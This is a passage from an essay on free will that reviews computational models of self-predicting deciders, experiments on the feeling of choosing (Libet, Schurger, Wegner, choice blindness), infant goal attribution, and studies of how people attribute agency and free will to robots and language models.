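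A thermostat is a decider, but it has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and can't model itself. Lloyd thinks it would hardly regard itself as free. The operating system of a computer or phone decides which programs run, can simulate other computers if it has enough memory, and has to allow for its own use of memory. It also has to run its algorithms to find out what they will decide. Lloyd says it seems to meet all the criteria for free will.

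That verdict goes beyond the test, which is about whether a system believes it is free. An operating system could meet Lloyd's conditions without having any belief about its freedom, because they don't require it to consider the question. Programmers could make an operating system answer questions about itself, but Lloyd accepts that a simple device wired to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" would prove nothing.

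Even if a decider comes to believe that it is free, the test doesn't show whether it is right. Lloyd says that compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain the illusion of free will. In either case, the decider can't predict all of its decisions.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that the speed of a prediction is irrelevant to whether someone is free. In their example, a cook called John makes a Canadian omelette in memory of his late wife. The night before, researchers scanned John and his flat, and locked a computer in a safe to simulate them. The computer correctly predicts the omelette. If this correct prediction casts doubt on John's freedom, it does so whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast.

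Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the simulation had to include something corresponding to John's thoughts about his wife. They conjecture that it typically would, however long it took, but they haven't proved this. If they are right, those thoughts are in a good sense the source of his breakfast, though the breakfast may still be determined.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that a certain kind of unpredictability is necessary for free will, but not the same thing as free will. List denies that freedom requires unpredictability.

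### A robot that takes the credit

Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, disagree with Lloyd about what causes the feeling of free will. They think it comes from recognising that there are choices and that selecting one will take more thought.

They describe a robot whose brain has many processors and one small short-term memory. At each clock tick, the processors compete to put an item, such as an idea, a question or an answer, into this memory. The winning item goes out to all the processors, and these broadcasts are the robot's conscious thoughts.

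Suppose the robot is playing chess and broadcasts the question "Which move should I make?" Some processors suggest moves, others work out the consequences, and after many broadcasts the robot settles on a move. During this time, the robot knows that it has at least two options, that it can evaluate them, and that the decision will come from itself. All of this is true even though the robot and its world are deterministic.

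Blum and Blum conclude that such a robot can "rightly and firmly believe in its own free will". By their definition of free will as the ability to violate physics, this belief is false, because they say nothing has that ability. But they also define the *exercise* of free will as choosing between options based on which seems best, and the robot is right to believe that it does this.

In Blum and Blum's account, the robot is conscious only of the broadcasts, not of the other exchanges between its processors, so a decision can seem to have no cause. The robot would be wrong to infer that the decision had none, but it doesn't have to infer this. Blum and Blum say it can answer "I don't know" when it can't explain a decision.

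### Not knowing and being able

In a 1989 article called "Epistemic Freedom", the philosopher David Velleman argued that people do mistake a licence to believe any of several things about their future for causal freedom. A waiter needs evidence to predict that a diner will order the pork. The diner herself can believe that she will order the pork, or that she will order the veal, without waiting for evidence, because whichever belief she settles on will lead her to order that dish.

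The decision-maker has this licence even in a deterministic world. The mistake is to infer from it that the past and the laws of nature leave both orders open. Velleman's account also relies on the disputed idea that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. A man can apparently intend to give up smoking while doubting that he will succeed.

A general objection to explaining the impression of freedom by ignorance is that not yet knowing what you will do is different from seeming able to do otherwise. Someone with hiccups doesn't know when the next one will come, but it doesn't seem to be up to her. Conversely, the regular customer knows she will order the pork and can still feel able to order the veal. Ignorance of one's future therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for the impression. This is a serious problem for Lloyd's explanation, and a similar problem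 led Pereboom to supplement epistemic openness with a condition about the efficacy of deliberation.

The other accounts handle these cases better. In McCarthy's and Blum and Blum's, the chooser represents each option as something that would follow from choosing it. The regular customer can represent the veal this way, but the person with hiccups can't represent her next hiccup that way. Velleman can say that believing a hiccup is coming doesn't make it come.

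An incompatibilist can still object that none of this amounts to the experience Searle describes, in which a person's reasons don't seem to force her decision. Thinking "I would get the veal if I chose it" is different from thinking "I could choose the veal with everything up to now exactly the same".

To get from the first thought to the second, a chooser needs a view about what fixes her choice. Greedy John's branching model doesn't include one, only two actions and two results. If he took the omission as evidence that nothing fixes his choice, he would be under an illusion of choice, like someone who concludes that a country is flat because the road map shows no hills. But John can choose without drawing that conclusion, and he takes the $2 million either way.

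## Experiments on the feeling of choosing

McCarthy's greedy John can choose without concluding that nothing determines his choice. Researchers have studied whether people draw that conclusion about their own choices, whether the feeling of having decided on an act matches what produced the act, and whether people can act without that feeling.

### What people mean by "I could have chosen otherwise"

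Philosophers often describe how choosing feels to them and assume it feels the same to everyone. In *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) instead surveyed 96 students in introductory philosophy classes who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined making a tough decision and then thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", and picked the answer closest to what they would mean. 62% meant they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind. 35% meant they could have done so "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same". The other 3% picked neither answer.

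If determinism is true, the second answer expresses an illusion of choice and the first doesn't.

An older experiment, which Nahmias and colleagues discuss, gave similar results but also showed how easily such reports change. In 1927 Honoria Wells published a study in which six people, including herself, chose between two drinks over hundreds of trials and described each choice right after making it. They usually reported that thoughts and desires came to them and that the choice followed. One said that a drink seemed to be doing the attracting. When they reported that they were missing something in the choice, they were told to watch for it closely, and they soon began to report a "consciousness of action", a phrase from theories they had studied.

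In *Phenomenal Abilities* (2013), Deery, Bedke and Nichols objected that the students in the 2004 survey were thinking about past decisions and may not have understood the answer options. In their own experiments, people faced a simple choice and rated how far they agreed that it felt as if they could take either option. Over 90% agreed. Those who agreed then read an explanation of determinism, under the name "causal completeness", and answered questions that checked whether they had understood it. Finally, they rated a statement about whether the feeling was consistent with determinism, on a scale of 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral.

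| Situation | Statement about what follows if determinism is true | People | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining steering a sled left or right | Something was mistaken about how the decision felt | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagining giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 35 | 5.60 |
| Really choosing between the tree charities | The same | 37 | 5.78 |
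| Really choosing between a tree charity and a childhood cancer charity | The same | 40 | 5.85 |
| Really choosing between two buttons, one with a bonus | The same | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button had the bonus | I knew which button had the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

Deery and colleagues conclude that people experience their choices as incompatible with determinism. The last row shows that people weren't just agreeing with everything. The researchers also meant it to test whether the feeling of openness is only a feeling of not knowing. However, Honma and Inarimori (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, point out that it tested ignorance of which button carries a bonus, while Pereboom's epistemic openness is about not knowing which button you will press.

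Honma and Inarimori also doubt that the participants understood determinism well enough. They cite a 2023 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, in which people passed a basic comprehension test and then rated further statements. About 95% of one group agreed with at least one statement implying that, under determinism, people's beliefs and desires have no effect on what they do, which doesn't follow from determinism.

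The wording of the statements also matters. Someone can agree that determinism would mean she "couldn't really have chosen differently" just because she understood the explanation. Her agreement doesn't show that her original feeling told her anything about the past and the laws of nature. The sled statement was more directly about the feeling, and participants agreed with it least of the five statements about choosing, though that may also be because the imaginary sled ride felt less like a real choice.

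The feeling may have no such detailed content. Capes quotes the philosopher Tim Bayne's remark that experience can no more represent whether determinism is true than it can represent the date the Taj Mahal was completed. According to Honma and Inarimori, Terence Horgan thinks people may confuse not experiencing their acts as determined with experiencing them as *not* determined. The surveys show that many people will describe their choices as undetermined when researchers offer them that description, but they don't yet show that most people have this impression while choosing.

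### Libet's clock

Libet's experiments are about the illusion of conscious causation. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues studied six students, one of whom provided little usable data. The students watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds, and flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. It is hard to see in a single trial, so the researchers averaged the recordings over 40 movements.

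When the students hadn't planned ahead, the signal began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and they reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before it. The gap of about 350 milliseconds is slightly longer than the figure Searle gives. In series where the students had planned some of the movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to act.

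This conclusion assumes that the act begins when the signal begins, and that people can tell when they felt a wish to within a fraction of a second. To apply it to choices in general, we must also assume that flicking a wrist for no reason is like choosing a meal or a career.

A further difficulty, raised in *The performance of mind* (2026), is that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to flick their fingers before any signal appeared. They had left only the exact moment open.

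### How noise can look like preparation

Suppose you toss a fair coin repeatedly, adding 1 to a score for heads and subtracting 1 for tails, and flick your wrist as soon as the score reaches 3. Just before the last toss, the score must have been 2. One toss earlier it must have been 1, because you would already have flicked at 3. If you do this many times and line up the records by the moment of the flick, they all end by climbing from 1 to 2 to 3. The climb looks like preparation for the flick even though the coin was fair throughout.

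Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the readiness potential arises in a similar way. In their model, activity in the brain changes from moment to moment like this:

change in activity = push − (leak × present activity) + noise

The push represents the instruction to move at some point, and the leak pulls the activity back down. Together they keep the activity just below a threshold, and the person moves when the noise happens to carry it over. The researchers chose the settings that best matched how long people waited before moving, and those settings also reproduced the shape of the average signal.

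They then predicted that if the activity is always drifting, it will sometimes be close to the threshold by chance, and someone who has to move at that moment should be unusually quick. To test this, they repeated Libet's task but sometimes interrupted people with a click, after which they had to press a button at once. The fastest responses followed a drift in the signal that had begun well before the click. People couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they couldn't predict it.

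If this model is right, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, so the start of the build-up isn't an unconscious decision. Schurger and colleagues put the crossing about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is roughly when their participants reported feeling the urge to move. This removes Libet's main reason for thinking that the conscious wish comes too late to matter. It doesn't show that the wish helps cause the movement, and Schurger and colleagues leave that open.

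### Choices that matter

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. Eighteen people pressed one of two keys to choose between two charities. In some trials, their choice decided which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key they pressed.

People took about 2.3 seconds over the meaningful choices and 1 second over the arbitrary ones. Their meaningful choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, compared with 52% for the arbitrary choices, about the rate expected by chance. The readiness potential appeared clearly before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no clear sign of it before the meaningful ones.

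This fits Schurger's model, because someone who prefers one charity doesn't need noise to choose between them. The evidence that the signal was completely absent is only moderate. Analysed individually, five of the 18 participants showed a significant build-up before meaningful choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to generalise from wrist flicks to decisions people care about. It doesn't show whether conscious thought produced the donations.

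A more recent study, which the researchers describe in Scientific American, also compared kinds of choice, in this case free and forced ones. People either chose between two coloured balloons or had to pick the only balloon on the screen. In both cases, a brain signal climbed steadily to the same level just before the choice, and it climbed faster when people decided faster. If the signal tracks how a decision forms, free choices may form in much the same way as forced ones.

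### Asking before the act

People in Libet's task reported the time of their wish to move after they had moved, and the movement itself may have affected their answer. *Primary motor cortex and free will*, from the Swiss university EPFL, reports that people perceive an intention and the movement that follows it as closer together in time than they are. The wish could therefore have come earlier than Libet's participants thought.

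Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, avoided this problem by interrupting people before they acted. In two experiments with 51 people in total, participants typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. At unpredictable moments between words, the researchers played a tone and asked participants whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. From the answers, the researchers estimated that people became aware of an intention more than a second before they would have started typing.

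This is much earlier than the 200 milliseconds in Libet's experiment, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The question may make people notice an intention they would otherwise have noticed later or not at all. Unlike flicking a wrist, typing "giraffe" also requires finding the word first.

The relationship between the readiness potential and awareness is also unclear. Huang and colleagues interrupted people and found that a similar signal had been stronger just before the interruption when people said they had been about to type. *Probing for intentions* also used interruptions, but found that the early build-up was unrelated to whether people reported being aware of preparing to move. *Tuning into the brain* (2025) suggests that the signal may sometimes prompt people to report an intention. If so, Libet's comparison is hard to interpret, because the signal may affect the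 reports he compared it with.

### Feeling responsible for someone else's act

In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published an experiment in which people felt they had intended something that another person had done. Each of 51 students sat opposite someone who secretly worked for the experimenters. Together they moved a small board attached to a computer mouse to move a cursor over a picture of toys and other objects. They stopped about every 30 seconds, and the student rated how much he or she had intended the stop. The student also wore headphones and heard words, some of which named objects in the picture.

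On some trials, the experimenters' helper forced the cursor to stop at an object, such as a swan. The average rating of intention was roughly 60% when the student heard "swan" a few seconds or less before the stop, and roughly 45% when the student heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Wegner concluded that people feel they willed an act when a relevant thought comes just before it and they see no other likely cause. On this view, the feeling is an inference and can be wrong.

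The effect is smaller than people sometimes suggest. The students shared control of the cursor, so they had good reason to be unsure who had stopped it, and the word raised their ratings by only about 15 points. The experiment shows that the feeling of having willed something can be mistaken in an ambiguous situation. We would need a further argument to conclude that it is mistaken when a diner says "pork", because errors in ambiguous situations don't show that the feeling is usually wrong.

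Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, takes Wegner's view to be that one brain system produces actions while a separate one produces the experience of willing them. On this view, the second system interprets what we do but doesn't cause it. Nahmias thinks Wegner's evidence for this is inconclusive. Carruthers (2007), in *The illusion of conscious will*, also rejects many of Wegner's arguments, but finds more promise in one based on the fact that people constantly interpret their own behaviour. He thinks even this argument has a gap, because some theories distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slower, reflective thinking. A defender of conscious decisions could look for their influence in slow reflection, which Wegner's cursor task hardly involved.

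Skilled typists make a similar mistake about their own errors. In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly changed what appeared on typists' screens, correcting some of their errors and inserting others. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors, but their fingers slowed only after errors they had really made. Some process controlling their typing therefore detected their errors more accurately than their conscious judgement did.

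### Defending a choice you didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a different kind of mistake in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

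People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The others often gave reasons that couldn't have explained their original choice. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

The researchers called this choice blindness. It shows that people can invent reasons for a choice without realising it, which casts some doubt on the reasons they give when there has been no swap. But the swap came after the choice, so the man may have pointed to a face because he really preferred it, then forgotten which one it was. The stakes were also low, so we can't assume that the diner would fail to notice if the waiter brought her fish, or that she would praise it as the pork she had ordered.

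### A choice that seems earlier than it was

In 2016 the psychologists Adam Bear and Paul Bloom tested whether people sometimes think they made a choice earlier than they did. In their first experiment, 25 people saw five white circles and quickly chose one in their heads. After a delay of up to a second, a random circle turned red. They then reported whether they had chosen that circle, chosen another one, or run out of time.

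If people had always chosen before the change, those who said they had been in time should have reported choosing the red circle 20% of the time. When the delay was long, their answers were close to this. When it was very short, they reported choosing the red circle more than 30% of the time. Bear and Bloom suggest that people sometimes hadn't finished choosing when the circle turned red. The red circle caught their attention and influenced their choice, but they felt they had chosen first.

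Another possible explanation is that people who weren't sure what they had chosen tended to say it was the red circle. This would be a mistake in memory or reporting, not in the experience of choosing. Bear and Bloom argue against a simple bias because the effect depended on the delay, but people may be less sure when they have had less time. A second experiment, in which people chose between two coloured circles, gave a similar result. In both experiments, people had to choose quickly and had no reason to prefer one option over another. Someone who has spent five minutes choosing from a menu is unlikely to be wrong about whether she had decided before she was asked for her order.

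### Acting without the feeling

People can act without feeling that they have decided to. Even in Libet's experiment, three of the five students whose data he used said some of their movements had surprised them, because they hadn't been aware of any wish to move. Much skilled and habitual behaviour also happens without a feeling of deciding. A typist doesn't feel herself decide to press each key, and a man may lock his front door while thinking about a meeting.

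These are ordinary cases of agency on most accounts. The man locks the door on purpose and would notice if the key didn't turn, so it would be hard to defend a theory on which he acts only if he first experiences deciding.

Capes describes another kind of case, an emergency in which he pulled his toddler out of the way of traffic. He knew what he was doing, but letting the child run in front of a bus didn't seem to him like a real option. He seems to have acted intentionally without feeling that the alternative was open.

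In anarchic hand syndrome, a person's hand does things she doesn't want it to do. The syndrome can follow damage to the front of the brain or to the connection between its two halves. The neurologist Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a woman who was dismayed to see her left hand pick up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. People with the syndrome may have to hold the hand down with the other one.

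The movements are purposeful, since the hand reaches for an object and grasps it, but it is doubtful that the woman is the one acting. She doesn't want to eat the bones, which counts against her agency on Davidson's view. On Frankfurt's view, a mechanism in her guides the hand, but she doesn't. Burge would probably agree, because the movement seems to come from a subsystem, not the whole organism. One could argue that part of her brain wants the bones and is itself an agent, but she would still be right that *she* didn't do it.

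Some people with schizophrenia have passivity experiences, in which they feel that an outside force is controlling their movements. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a typist who said that her fingers picked up a pen but that she didn't control them. She compared herself to a puppet on cosmic strings.

Frankfurt's spider was not acting when a boy moved its legs with strings, but there are no strings in the typist's case. The psychologist Chris Frith has proposed that the brain normally predicts the sensations its own movements will cause, and that a fault in this process can make a person's own movement feel like someone else's. Some evidence for this comes from touch. Most people find a stroke on the palm less intense when they do it themselves than when someone else does, but in a study published in 2000, patients with passivity experiences or hallucinated voices felt little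 difference.

If the typist's fingers go where she means them to, and would adjust if the pen rolled away, there is a good case that she is picking up the pen and is wrong to think she isn't. This is more disputed than the front door case, because some philosophers may think a person has to recognise an act as her own for it to count as hers. The answer also depends on the patient, since someone who feels a force making him do something he doesn't want to do is more like the woman with the anarchic hand.

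*Free Will in the Light of Neuropsychiatry* uses both disorders, together with Libet's work, to argue that consciousness never initiates action. That conclusion is too strong. The disorders show that complex movements can occur without a feeling of control, as habits do, but a conscious decision to resign could still help cause someone to write the resignation letter.

### Why none of this tests determinism

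Only the surveys are directly relevant to the illusion of choice, because they ask whether people think they could have chosen differently with everything else the same. They test only whether people have this impression, not whether it is false. The experiments by Libet, Schurger, Maoz, Wegner, and Bear and Bloom are relevant to the illusion of conscious causation, as are the typists' errors and the disorders of control. Choice blindness is less directly relevant to that illusion, since it concerns whether people know their reasons.

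To test whether the man who chose schnitzel could have chosen spaghetti under exactly the same conditions, a researcher would have to restore the whole world to its earlier state and see what he did. Nobody can do this, even for a single brain. Predicting choices from brain activity doesn't answer the question either. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they reported deciding, but the predictions were right only about 60% of the time. A determinist can blame the errors on detail the scanner missed, while a libertarian can say that the earlier activity made one button more likely without determining the choice. Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle the question, because something undetermined could have happened just before the scan.

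The noise in Schurger's model doesn't count against determinism. "Noise" here means fluctuations unrelated to any reason for moving now, and these could be fully determined. Nahmias notes in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* that physics is the science that might show whether determinism is true. The sciences of the mind matter to free will in other ways, such as by showing how much control people have.

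The feeling of choosing can't settle the question either. Capes quotes Pereboom's argument that our experience would be the same if our decisions were determined and we didn't know enough about their causes. Capes still thinks the feeling gives us some reason to believe we have free will. He compares it to seeing an apple on a table, which gives us reason to believe an apple is there even though we can't see the genes that make it an apple. This seems fair, but it supports compatibilism as much as libertarianism.

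## When people attribute purpose, agency and free will

People can consult their own experience of choosing, though it may be unreliable. When they judge whether something else has purpose, agency or free will, they have to rely on how it behaves or what someone tells them about it. They attribute purpose very easily, but free will much less readily.

### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 female students to watch it and write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometric terms, though she still called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected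 story.

A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 97% described the large triangle with words like aggressive, mean or dominating, and 92% said the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight.

The shapes have no faces or limbs, so viewers had only movement to go on. Heider and Simmel thought viewers saw a fight because of the sudden impacts, and saw the small triangle and the disc as allies because they often moved together. When 44 other students watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. (The questions they had to answer already called the shapes persons, which must have helped.)

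Viewers also distinguished acting from merely moving. The door moves too, but everyone in the first group who saw the shapes as living beings thought the shapes were moving the door, rather than the door moving the shapes.

Nothing in the film indicates that a shape experiences a choice. Some viewers imagined one anyway, as in one story about a girl who hesitates before going into a room. They probably imagined the hesitation because they already saw the disc as a girl trying to get away from someone.

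### What babies expect

Adults have seen many chases and fights, so they may be projecting familiar human stories onto the shapes. Infants have seen far fewer. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested 12-month-olds with an animation in which a ball repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. Once the infants had got used to this, the experimenters removed the barrier. The ball then either went straight to the other ball or made the same jump as before.

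The infants looked longer at the unnecessary jump. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) reports the same result at nine months. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign that an event has violated an infant's expectations. Novelty can't easily explain the longer looking here, because the infants had already seen the jump many times. Other infants first saw the ball jump when the barrier was behind it, out of its way. They didn't seem to develop the same expectation, presumably because the jump had never helped the ball get anywhere.

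In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys. After she swapped the toys, the infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy in the old place than when it grasped the original toy in its new place. Csibra cites this as evidence that infants as young as six months notice the outcome of an action, but he points out that it doesn't show they think the hand reaches *in order to* get the toy. The jumping ball is better evidence of that, because the infants' expectations depended on whether the barrier made the jump necessary.

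The result about efficiency has held up well. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* describes a later experiment in which 24 12-month-olds looked longer when a character took a needless detour. The data were about 324 times as likely if infants look longer at such detours as if they don't. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies to examine the long-standing worry that looking times are hard to interpret. According to OneNeuro (2024), it found that looking at unexpected events and looking at merely new ones are separate behaviours. An infant's age best predicted the first, and how quickly the infant had got bored earlier best predicted the second.

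Infants can do without several cues that one might expect them to need:

- **Self-movement.** Infants of 12 months are more likely to attribute a goal to something that moves by itself. But at both nine and 12 months they still attribute one when the animation gives no sign of self-movement, as long as the movement is efficient.
- **Success.** In another animation, a large ball chases a small one but never catches it. After the experimenters widened a gap that had been too narrow for the large ball, 12-month-olds looked longer if it still went the long way round.
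- **A known preference.** *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* found that infants expect something to keep pursuing the same object when new ones appear, provided its earlier action was efficient.

To judge a jump inefficient, an infant must in some way compare it with the shorter route. So the infant may well represent alternatives when attributing a purpose to the ball, but nothing suggests that the ball does.

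Infants also notice what a person was free to do. In a 2002 study by Gergely and colleagues, 14-month-olds watched a woman light up an object by touching it with her forehead. Most infants later copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket round her shoulders, as if the infants understood that she would otherwise have used a hand. This shows that they were sensitive to the options the woman had, but not that they considered what she believed about them.

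Csibra doubts that infants this young are attributing beliefs or desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. We can say that it crossed to get to the other side, or that it *wanted* to be on the other side. The first explanation involves only the goal, the road and the crossing, and it predicts the chicken's route just as well. If Csibra is right, people can attribute purposes before they can attribute beliefs or desires.

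### What looks like an agent

Something can also look like an agent because of how it responds. Beier and Carey (2013) argue that infants detect agents partly from back-and-forth interaction, either with the infant or between two other parties. Csibra describes experiments in which 12-month-olds looked where a non-human object turned if it had reacted to their movements and sounds.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adults judged who was to blame in stories where a person and an AI system together hack bank accounts. When one simply told the other to do it, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When the hacker had more autonomy, they blamed the hacker more, whether it was the human or the AI.

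In four experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI as autonomous, able to feel, both or neither (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*). People rated the AI as more autonomous when they were told it could feel. This effect was larger than the effect of calling the AI autonomous on ratings of its ability to feel.

Studies like these don't always separate purpose from agency. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) measures the agency people see in AI systems by averaging two answers, one about making plans and working towards goals, the other about self-control. If someone thinks a chess program plans well but has no self-control, her answers would average to a middling score, which hides how readily she attributed a purpose to it.

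### What people mean by free will

In 2014 the psychologists Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle studied whether people think free will requires a soul or only the ability to choose without constraint. They described imaginary agents that differed in whether they had a soul and how able they were to choose. People's judgements of an agent's free will and how much it was to blame depended strongly on whether they thought it could choose and hardly at all on whether they thought it had a soul.

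Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) use this finding to explain why texts that weaken people's belief in free will have little or no effect on their moral judgements. They suggest that people judging a wrongdoer consider whether the wrongdoer was able to choose, and that their general opinion about free will doesn't affect the judgement.

Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019), in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*, reached a similar conclusion from five experiments with 1,596 people. Participants gave lower ratings of free will to a person who lacked a soul or was subject to unconscious influences, but apparently only because they doubted that the person could make conscious decisions.

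These results count against the idea that the ordinary concept is mainly about souls. They don't show whether people think a free choice must be metaphysically open. List cites research suggesting that people commonly picture free choice as a fork in the road, but many compatibilists can accept this picture too.

### Robots and chatbots

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall asked 324 students about either humans or robots that look, talk and act just like humans. Both groups read about the same behaviour. In one scene, for example, Ryan stands in a shop for a minute, hesitating between two kinds of cereal he is holding, then puts one back. The students still attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, by about 1.5 standard deviations according to the reported statistics.

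In a second study, 278 students read that such robots either were conscious, with real pain and emotions, or only appeared to be. They attributed slightly more free will to the conscious robots (about 0.24 standard deviations, only just statistically significant) but didn't consider them any more morally responsible. Whether the robots learned from experience or had all their knowledge programmed in made no detectable difference in either study.

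The effect of consciousness on whether students attributed free will to the robots disappeared once the researchers took into account how far students thought the robots could feel emotions. Ratings of the robots' ability to experience things like sounds and smells didn't help explain the effect. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people grant free will to things that can care about what happens to them. This is plausible, but students willing to grant robots one human quality may just have been more willing to grant them others.

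An earlier study by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd seems to have found a stronger effect. People read about a robot that stole or returned a wallet, and they tended to call it free if they were told it was conscious, but not if they were told it wasn't. But Shepherd's conscious robots also "consciously deliberate about what to do", a detail that Nahmias and colleagues left out of their description. Deliberation may therefore explain part of the stronger effect.

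Surveys about existing AI systems also suggest that people rarely grant them free will. In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) asked participants whether a self-driving car "acted freely" and whether a man with his hands on the wheel did. They attributed free will more to the man, but the study deserves little weight because it had only 25 participants and its statistics are unclear.

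Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, 470 American adults rated how much large language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Capacities such as reasoning and remembering averaged 4.60, while those such as having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will averaged only 1.75. A short video presenting the models as companions raised the second average to 2.15 among those who watched it, compared with 1.62 among the other participants. A follow-up with 604 people in August 2025 also found that the video had an effect.

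People see a bully in a triangle but hardly any intentions in a chatbot, probably because the studies asked different questions. Heider and Simmel asked their first group what happened in a film, and calling a triangle a bully is a good way to describe it. Chen and colleagues asked what language models are really capable of. If Heider and Simmel had asked whether the triangle really had intentions, most of the students would presumably have said no.

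### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies whether the thing people are judging believes its options are open. Shepherd comes closest, but a robot can deliberate without believing that more than one option is metaphysically open. Nahmias and colleagues asked students whether the robots had the ability to do otherwise and could imagine alternatives, which measured what the students thought of the robots, not what the robots thought of their own options.

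An experiment could test this directly. People would read about a conscious robot that compares two cereals and buys the corn flakes. Its behaviour, feelings and reasoning would be the same in every version of the story. The versions would differ only in what the robot believes about its options and in whether both options really are open. To explain whether both are open, the researchers could adapt the story of Jill and the necklace so that the universe restarts from just before the robot decides.

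| What the robot believes | It buys the corn flakes after every restart | It sometimes buys the other cereal |
|---|---|---|
| It could take either, with everything up to now the same | Illusion of choice | True belief |
| It can take only one, and doesn't yet know which | True belief | False belief, but no illusion of choice |
| Nothing either way | No illusion | No illusion |

Participants would answer separate questions about whether the robot was trying to get something, whether taking the box was something it did, and whether it chose freely. The story would also have to say that the robot expects to take whichever cereal it judges better. Otherwise, people might assume that a robot with only one open option thinks its reasoning is pointless.

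If people think an agent has to believe that its options are open, they should be less willing to say that the robots in the lower two rows did something. If they think an agent has to be under an illusion, only the robot in the top left should qualify. The results with triangles and infants suggest instead that the robot's beliefs will make little difference to the first two questions. Free will is harder to predict. If belief had as small an effect on it as consciousness did in the robot study, the researchers would need about 270 people for each of the three beliefs, or roughly 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

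### From the word to the thing

If people called the robot an agent regardless of what it believed, this would be strong evidence that the *ordinary* idea of an agent doesn't include a belief in open options. A philosopher could still propose a stricter definition, but she would have to defend it by showing what it helps us explain, not by claiming that it is what everyone already means.

Agreement among observers also doesn't make something an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about AI systems, whose behaviour leads people to talk about intentions but shows at most that the systems act *as if* they had them. Heider and Simmel's 1944 film is a clearer case. They cut the shapes out of cardboard, laid them on a sheet of glass and moved them a short distance between exposures. Nearly every viewer could say what the large triangle was trying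 to do, but it moved only because someone moved it.
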